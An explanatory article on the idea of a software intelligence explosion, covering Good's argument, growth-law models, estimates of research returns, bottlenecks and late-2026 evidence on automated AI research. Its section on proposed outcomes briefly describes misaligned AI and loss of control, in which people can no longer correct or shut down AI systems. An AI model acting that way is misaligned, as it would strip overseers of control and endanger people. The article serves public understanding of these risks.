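# What a software intelligence explosion could mean for society: cancer cures, a century of progress in a decade, and human extinction

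## What is a software intelligence explosion, and what is said to follow from one?

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of progress take months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, all of the speed-up comes from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better computer chips. Neither has happened yet. People who take the possibility seriously disagree widely about what would follow. Their predictions include cures for most cancers, a century of technological progress in ten years, lasting rule by a handful of people, war between major powers, and human extinction. Others expect ordinary life would hardly change.

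### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote him sometimes leave out this condition.

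In a 1959 report, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good had written that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia" or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good (1962) hoped that there would eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. By 1966 he had taken an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and suggested a million times that for an ultraintelligent machine. He added that the value could be positive or negative, since the machine might secure humanity's survival or make humanity redundant. Alan Turing had voiced a similar worry in 1951. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes him as expecting machines to outstrip human powers before long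 and at some stage to take control.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess about the method was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, which is a fair description of today's systems.

The more serious problem with the reasoning is that a machine that can design a better machine does not guarantee an explosion. Each improvement may be much harder to find than the last, in which case the machines would keep getting better, but more and more slowly. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" occur, but did not address this possibility. Much of the later technical work is about whether an explosion would in fact follow.

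### The software version

Good's machine outdoes people at everything before the explosion begins. Modern versions of his argument start from something narrower, AI R&D automation, which is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) suppose that AI can do all of this work and that the stock of hardware then stops growing. If AI progress keeps accelerating through software alone, they call the result a software intelligence explosion. "Software" here covers nearly everything apart from the chips, including the design of neural networks, training methods, data, and the code that lets a model use tools or work alongside copies of itself.

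Assuming that hardware stays fixed isolates the effect of software improvements. It also addresses the common objection that AI cannot improve explosively because chips take too long to design and manufacture. In reality, compute (the hardware and processing time used to train, test and run AI systems) would probably keep growing, and Eth and Davidson note that this makes some kind of intelligence explosion more likely.

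*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates the feedback loops by their delays. When AI improves software, the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, though some improvements to an existing model take far less. When AI improves chip designs, manufacturers still need many months to fit the new technology into their factories and produce a useful stock of chips. When AI and robots increase the number of chips, they need new factories, which take years to build.

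Davidson and colleagues also expect companies to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can generate the training data from their own workflows. Chip designers, by contrast, work at other firms, pass much of their specialised knowledge from master to apprentice, and have to test their ideas on physical objects.

Automation would also suddenly increase the number of researchers. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can run many copies on the same chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that this would probably mean hundreds of thousands of copies in 2025 and many millions within a few years. But they caution that the first systems to match human experts may need to "think" for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one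 second. Ten million copies would then do only the work of a few thousand people until efficiency improved.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fizzles

Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes eighteen, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

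If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then a little over 1.1 months. The infinite series of these intervals adds up to eight months, at which point the model gives infinite progress. That is impossible because physical limits would intervene at some point, but nobody knows how far above human ability those limits lie.

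The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the one before. Researchers describe this using the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1. In the toy model, r is roughly 0.6 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion. Estimates for real AI research fall on both sides of 1.

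### A warning from inside the industry

For decades, only a few mathematicians, philosophers and small research groups studied this subject. By the mid-2020s it had reached official documents. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* lists a White House national security memorandum and the European Union's AI Act among the texts that treat AI building AI as a key concern. Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a paper with 22 authors, came out on 28 September that year.

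They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on modern neural networks, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). A few days later, Hinton said that the idea was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon, according to Dong (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

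The names show that the idea has entered the mainstream. They are weaker evidence that it is correct, partly because Eth and Davidson are among the 22, so the paper is not an independent check on their framework. Its central claim is also only that preliminary evidence suggests a software intelligence explosion is possible. The authors regard one as far from certain, as Olson (2026) stressed in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

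Chan and colleagues write that an explosion could be the most consequential technological development in history, and that it could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. They also write that it could move faster than society can adapt, weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another, and cause humanity to lose control of AI, which in the extreme case could lead to extinction.

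### Four links

Every one of these results depends on a chain of events:

1. AI systems automate AI research.
2. Software progress accelerates.
3. The resulting AI systems surpass human experts in most fields.
4. Those systems change the world outside the computer.

*From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter in the widely read essay series *Situational Awareness*, moves almost directly from automated AI research to vastly superhuman systems, then to robotics, an industrial explosion and decisive military advantage. But each of these steps depends on different facts, and any one could fail while the others held.

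The evidence is strongest for the automation of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of the company's research and engineering work that AI did with at most broad human oversight grew from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated at least a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028.

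However, the remaining work may matter more than its share suggests. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. If people had to keep doing even a tenth of the work, research could go at most ten times faster, even if every human researcher moved onto that tenth. A step that limits the whole process because AI cannot speed it up much is called a bottleneck. Observers also disagree about what the current figures mean. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes some who see the start of Good's feedback loop and others who see something closer to the arrival of spreadsheets.

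Even if AI research is fully automated, software progress could slow down rather than keep accelerating. New ideas may become harder to find too quickly for that, researchers may run short of data or of compute for experiments, and long training runs may set a minimum time for each round of improvement. Even then, Eth and Davidson calculate that software could improve quickly for about a year before it slowed, and the slower feedback loops through chip design and chip production might drive progress later.

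An AI system that is very good at AI research would not automatically be very good at everything else. It can test a change to a program and see at once whether the change helped, but feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive. "Superhuman AI" can mean AI that outperforms the best human experts in one field or in most fields, so the term needs a qualifier each time. Chan and colleagues think that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cyber operations long before it becomes superhuman in most fields, which would give society more time to respond.

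Even AI that surpassed experts in most fields would have to wait for experiments, supplies of specialised materials and regulators. Slow institutions and factories could delay the benefits of such AI more than the harms. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and administer it to one recipient at a time.

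Because the links come in sequence, their probabilities multiply. If each had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, to pick a number for illustration, the chance that all four hold would be about 24%. Published forecasts often cover only part of the chain. They are conditional, which means they give the probability of an outcome if something else happens first, such as rapid AI progress by 2030. Anyone who reads them as overall probabilities will overstate both the promise and the danger. The forecasters include AI researchers and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions but may not be experts in the subject.

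### The proposed outcomes

The hopeful predictions have two well-known sources. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he expects AI to eliminate most cancers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade.

Chan and colleagues cite Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) on the seizure of power, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on the danger that rivals would strike first to stop a competitor's intelligence explosion.

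The argument for extinction usually involves misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. The argument does not require the AI systems to be malicious. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on AI risk, thought the danger was indifference, because people need scarce resources to survive and AI systems might have other uses for those resources. Surveys often combine extinction, the death of all humans, with permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their say over humanity's future.

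| Proposed outcome | Main proponent | Links it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Most cancers cured | Amodei | All four, with superhuman AI in biology, and with laboratories, clinical trials and regulators that can keep up |
| A century of progress in a decade | MacAskill and Moorhouse | All four, across many sciences at once |
| Concentrated power or war | Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (coups); Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (war) | Automation and acceleration, then superhuman AI in a few fields such as cyber operations, and a lead that rivals cannot match or are afraid of |
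| Extinction | Singularity Institute | All four, together with misaligned AI and loss of control |
| Little visible change | The observers in CSET's report who see ordinary tools | None: a break at any link leaves only the slower effects of ordinary AI progress |

More than one of these outcomes could occur. A government could use the same systems to cure cancers and to make itself impossible to remove from power, and a century's worth of new technology would include new weapons.

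These outcomes also depend on the explosion to different degrees. AI might cure most cancers without one, since steady progress could eventually produce a superhuman biologist, and an explosion would mainly make the cures come sooner. Speed matters more for the dangers, because a misaligned system or an attempted coup is easier to stop when people have years to notice it, and an explosion could leave them only months.

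## How fast and how large could the explosion be?

Society would have much more to adjust to if an explosion packed ten years of AI progress into one year than if it packed in three. About three years separated GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, from the first ChatGPT, and about three more separated ChatGPT from o3, a model that works through a problem before it answers. Schools, employers and governments had those three years to adjust to each step. In an explosion, they would have twelve months to adjust to one step of that size if three years of progress were packed into one, or to more than three such steps if ten were.

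In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden measure AI progress in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Effective compute for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress at that rate is a thousandfold increase and ten years is a ten-billion-fold increase. They cite researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold increase, or six years' worth, might allow a thousand times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. On that estimate, a company that started with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top human experts would end up with 30 million that were far better.

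### The growth law

Most estimates of speed start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, E is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and effort stays constant, A's percentage growth rate falls over time.

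While people do the research, E grows mainly when companies hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with a multiple of A gives:

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ−β)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort, so the dividing line is r = 1. When software and effort both grow at steady rates, r also equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data.

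The following figures are illustrative calculations and don't come from any published estimate. They are based on the assumptions that λ is 1 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| r | β | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | Time for all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 4.5 years |
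| 1.33 | 0.75 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 2.5 years |

Nine doublings make the software 512 times as efficient in every row, but they take four times as long when r is 0.8 as when it is 1.33. Forecasting the speed therefore requires knowing r to within a few tenths, and nobody has measured it that precisely.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill (2025), who estimated r for three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the explosion threshold of 1. But the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third is entirely above 1.

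Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which is a rough proxy. Compute was growing quickly over the same period, and some of the gains they credit to better software may have depended on it. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. However, most estimates of r leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, and counting these would raise r.

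Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate a timetable. Averaged across the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

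Some of these inputs look generous. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23.

The starting pace matters more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or one doubling every 13 months. Starting from that pace, the tenfold speed-up would take more than four years. Leading companies may well improve faster than public methods for small models, but it is hard to know by how much.

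The timetable could also be too slow, because Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out the jump that would come from suddenly adding millions of AI researchers.

A more basic problem is that the equation treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that, if this were right, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He splits software progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on each.

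Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. The share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, and accounting for them would lower the 49%.

### From r to size

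The value of r determines whether progress speeds up after full automation. The size of the explosion also depends on how fast progress is at the start and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate all three.

They imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed, which multiplies the research workforce by 900. They assume that software progress immediately becomes between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They based this range partly on surveys, including one in which five AI researchers expected overall progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. For r, they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting somewhat for limited compute.

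The assumed limits involve the most guesswork. Davidson and Houlden think training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and they add possible gains beyond that. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements. In their model, r falls as software approaches this limit and reaches zero there.

They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges:

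| AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These probabilities are conditional on full automation of AI research and assume that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality. The model is conservative in one respect, because it holds compute constant. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of overall progress into one requires six years' worth of software progress. If software's share is larger, less software progress is needed.

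The figures in the second row are low largely because of the ceiling. Ten years of progress requires ten tenfold improvements, so it is impossible at any value of r if the limit is only eight tenfold improvements away. Davidson and Houlden rule out thirty years of progress in one year, which would take thirty tenfold improvements, unless a fundamentally new kind of AI is developed. Some other forecasters expect a faster explosion, and others a smaller one. The median forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is faster than about 80% of Davidson and Houlden's simulations. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a single tenfold improvement. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

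### Could growth run away entirely?

Taken literally, the growth law implies that A becomes infinite on a definite date whenever r is above 1. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In practice, one AI system has to help build the next, and Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period, so progress stays finite however much each generation gains.

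Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time, as it would be if a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. To reach infinity, generation times would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers doubled their own computing speed in two years, they would need one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after, so the infinite series of doublings would take four years in total.

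Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could fall anywhere near zero. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI takes over more of the loop, then settle into a very fast but steady exponential once the loop is as short as it can get, and finally level off. The danger remains even without infinite growth. If automation made AI research only ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, it would still produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

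His analysis also implies that a few years of accelerating progress would be some evidence that an explosion is under way but can't prove it, because the same data could fit a process that soon flattens out.

### Bottlenecks inside AI research

The most serious objection to forecasts of a fast explosion is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. If the AI workforce grows a thousandfold on the same chips, each AI researcher has a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Whether this stops an explosion depends on how far thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, and if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

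Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using changes in the companies' mix of the two between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. They then assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, and measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments contribute nothing, and a software explosion becomes very implausible.

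The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute, a ratio the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments and might learn to do it better, although the value of some ideas may only be clear at full scale. Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at exactly 1, between the two estimates, so their 60% is too high if the lower estimate is correct.

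Tasks that resist automation are another possible limit. If people must do a tenth of the work, research can speed up at most tenfold, but this cap rises as their share of the work falls. With the values that Tadepalli uses, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the maximum research output about sixfold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) finds that sufficiently fast automation could in principle produce an explosion even while some tasks remain difficult to automate. But its model includes hardware research as well as software, so it gives weaker support for an explosion through software alone. Chan and colleagues also point out that there is no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

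Human involvement already slows AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's report that sessions with its AI model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. People at the leading companies also still set the overall research direction and decide whether to train or release a model. The resulting delays give companies a strong incentive to hand these decisions to AI.

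Long training runs also limit the speed of progress. If each run takes about three months, only four can run in sequence in a year. To fit three years of progress into that year, each new model would need about 5.6 times the effective compute of the last. To fit in ten years of progress, each would need more than 300 times as much as the last, which looks far less achievable.

Companies can partly get around this by improving a model after its main training run, or by spending efficiency gains on shorter runs. When Davidson and Houlden added the second option to their model, their overall conclusion held. But there is no direct evidence on how much either approach can help.

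Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress. That matters more if Patel and Han are right that data has contributed more to progress than model design has. AI systems can generate their own training material where they can check their answers quickly, which is easier in AI research than in biology. So a shortage might limit how broadly capable the systems become more than how quickly they improve at AI research.

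### Where things stand in late 2026

Pistillo and colleagues report that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and engineering with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March, and that the company had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research is going as a result.

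The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year. Outsiders cannot check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

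Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in a running online thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. AI agents were still too weak to have caused that speedup, and the likely reason was a new way of training models to reason. Anthropic may have had the same boost a year later.

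Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account, since progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. A new training method could speed up progress just once, whereas Cotra's extrapolation needs each speed-up to lead to another. The METR team also thought that other factors had probably played a larger role than AI assistance in late 2025, so both explanations may be partly right.

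A second measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

This does not mean that AI has made research seven times as fast. Another pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated ideas and spare compute all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. Loss also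 doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index.

On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore speed up at that stage without changing its loss curve.

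Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in chips or human staff. Drawing on their analysis, Chan and colleagues judged in September that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough for this to happen, but that the newest systems were probably getting close.

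## Could it compress a century of progress into a decade?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster AI research would speed up research in many other fields, and that a century of technological progress would more likely than not fit into ten years. Amodei expects something similar in biology. The ten years would begin once AI systems contribute as much thinking to research as all human researchers together. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it much sooner. Their forecast assumes that nobody agrees to slow AI down.

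Technological progress here means scientific discoveries and feats of engineering as well as new products. The calculations measure it by productivity, which is how much an economy can produce with a given amount of labour and equipment. In the model, productivity normally grows by 1.25% a year, so a century of progress makes an economy about 3.5 times as productive. Fitting that into a decade would require productivity to grow by about 13% a year.

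### The twentieth century at ten times the speed

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. Pilots first cross the Pacific nonstop in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

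Even if technology advanced ten times as fast, people would not think, learn or negotiate ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed schedules. The decade would therefore not be the same history in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second comparison to show this, in which technology advances at its normal pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

One of their examples is the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. The delay may have been due to a rule requiring it to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. If technology moved ten times as fast, those 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now.

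### How the hundred years are calculated

The argument starts from a difference in growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing 25-fold a year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. Each year, better software cut the compute needed to run a model of a given ability about tenfold, and the compute available for running models grew about 2.5-fold.

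That difference has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small part of the research, but it has a large effect once AI's contribution matches the human total. Suppose people and AI each contribute one unit of effort. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI's contribution grows fivefold a year, so the total rises from two units to about six after one year and 26 after two. Over ten years, AI's contribution grows about ten-million-fold. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

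Only the aggressive scenario includes a software intelligence explosion. In the conservative scenario, companies can no longer increase the compute they use for training, software efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, and the compute for running AI doubles each year. A century of progress in a decade could therefore happen without an explosion, if AI first became good enough to replace human researchers. Even with a fixed stock of chips, improving software efficiency 2.5-fold a year would multiply research effort almost 10,000 times in ten years. Whether software could keep improving that fast depends on r, the returns to research effort.

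More effort does not bring proportionally more progress, so MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same growth law that researchers apply to AI software, with A now standing for the technology of the whole economy. They set λ at 0.75, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast. They set β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. They base this on an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that the effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate.

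For the economy as a whole, λ/β is therefore about 0.31, far below the threshold of 1. Technological progress in general would slow down if it depended on its own feedback loop alone. Sustained growth requires an ever larger research effort, which AI provides in this argument.

The required increase has two parts. Making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much effort, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. But ideas would then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% just to keep up the new pace. Over ten years, that is another 29-fold increase:

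21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

The conservative scenario supplies about 16,000 times more than this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would produce over 300 years of progress in the decade. The margin is so large that errors in the growth rates are unlikely to overturn the result. A much bigger weakness is the assumption that thinking can replace everything else that goes into research.

### If a fifth of the work cannot go faster

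Suppose a research project takes ten years, and two of them go on experiments that no one can speed up. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take two years, so it could go at most five times as fast. In general, if a share f of the work stays at its old pace and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

A century in a decade requires a tenfold speed-up, so less than a tenth of the work can stay at its old pace. The table shows how much the total depends on the slow fifth:

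| Speed-up of the other four-fifths | Slow fifth unchanged | Slow fifth twice as fast | Slow fifth four times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 5.6 times | 7.7 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 9.3 times | 17 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |

Once AI has made the other four-fifths of the work a hundred times as fast, speeding up that part further barely shortens the project, but doubling the speed of the slow fifth nearly doubles the speed of the whole project.

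MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that researchers would reorganise their work around the bottleneck. If experiments were scarce and thinking was abundant, it would make sense to use the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choose and design the best experiments and analyse every result in great detail. AI could also reanalyse existing data. People freed from this thinking could run more experiments in parallel, and robots could later take over from them.

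Simulation could replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. They add that laboratory methods still reveal details important for drug design that AlphaFold does not. AlphaFold also learned from structures that people had spent decades measuring, and many fields have no comparable collection of data.

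Parallel experiments help when the delay comes from trying one thing after another. If a team needs ten rounds of tests lasting three months each, testing many more options in each round might cut that to four rounds and save a year and a half. But a study of how a forest responds to ten years of warming takes ten years, even if the team studies many forests at once.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also account for physical limits, but more roughly. They weight thinking at 70% and physical work and equipment at 30%, based on how research budgets divide between staff and other costs. This and other allowances raise the required increase in effort to about 10,000-fold, still far less than the increase in the conservative scenario. But they assume that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment, so their formula has no upper limit. The fixed fifth is the opposite extreme,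 where extra thinking cannot help at all. Real research lies somewhere between the two, and its position there determines whether a century of progress could fit into a decade.

A footnote in their paper shows how much the choice of formula matters. At the suggestion of the economist Phil Trammell, they consider a model in which each tenfold increase in researchers adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, which is only about 13 times faster. They concede that once the model also accounts for ideas getting harder to find, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

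### Factories that build factories

Robots could also remove physical bottlenecks outside the laboratory. At present, extra machines are of limited use without people to operate them. If AI-controlled robots could do almost all manual work, factories could produce the parts for more robots, power stations and factories, and industry could keep growing without more workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion. The new factories and power stations could also make and power more chips for AI.

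They illustrate the pace with automated factories that each take two years to build another. If three-quarters of them build more factories and the rest make other goods, the number of factories grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half years.

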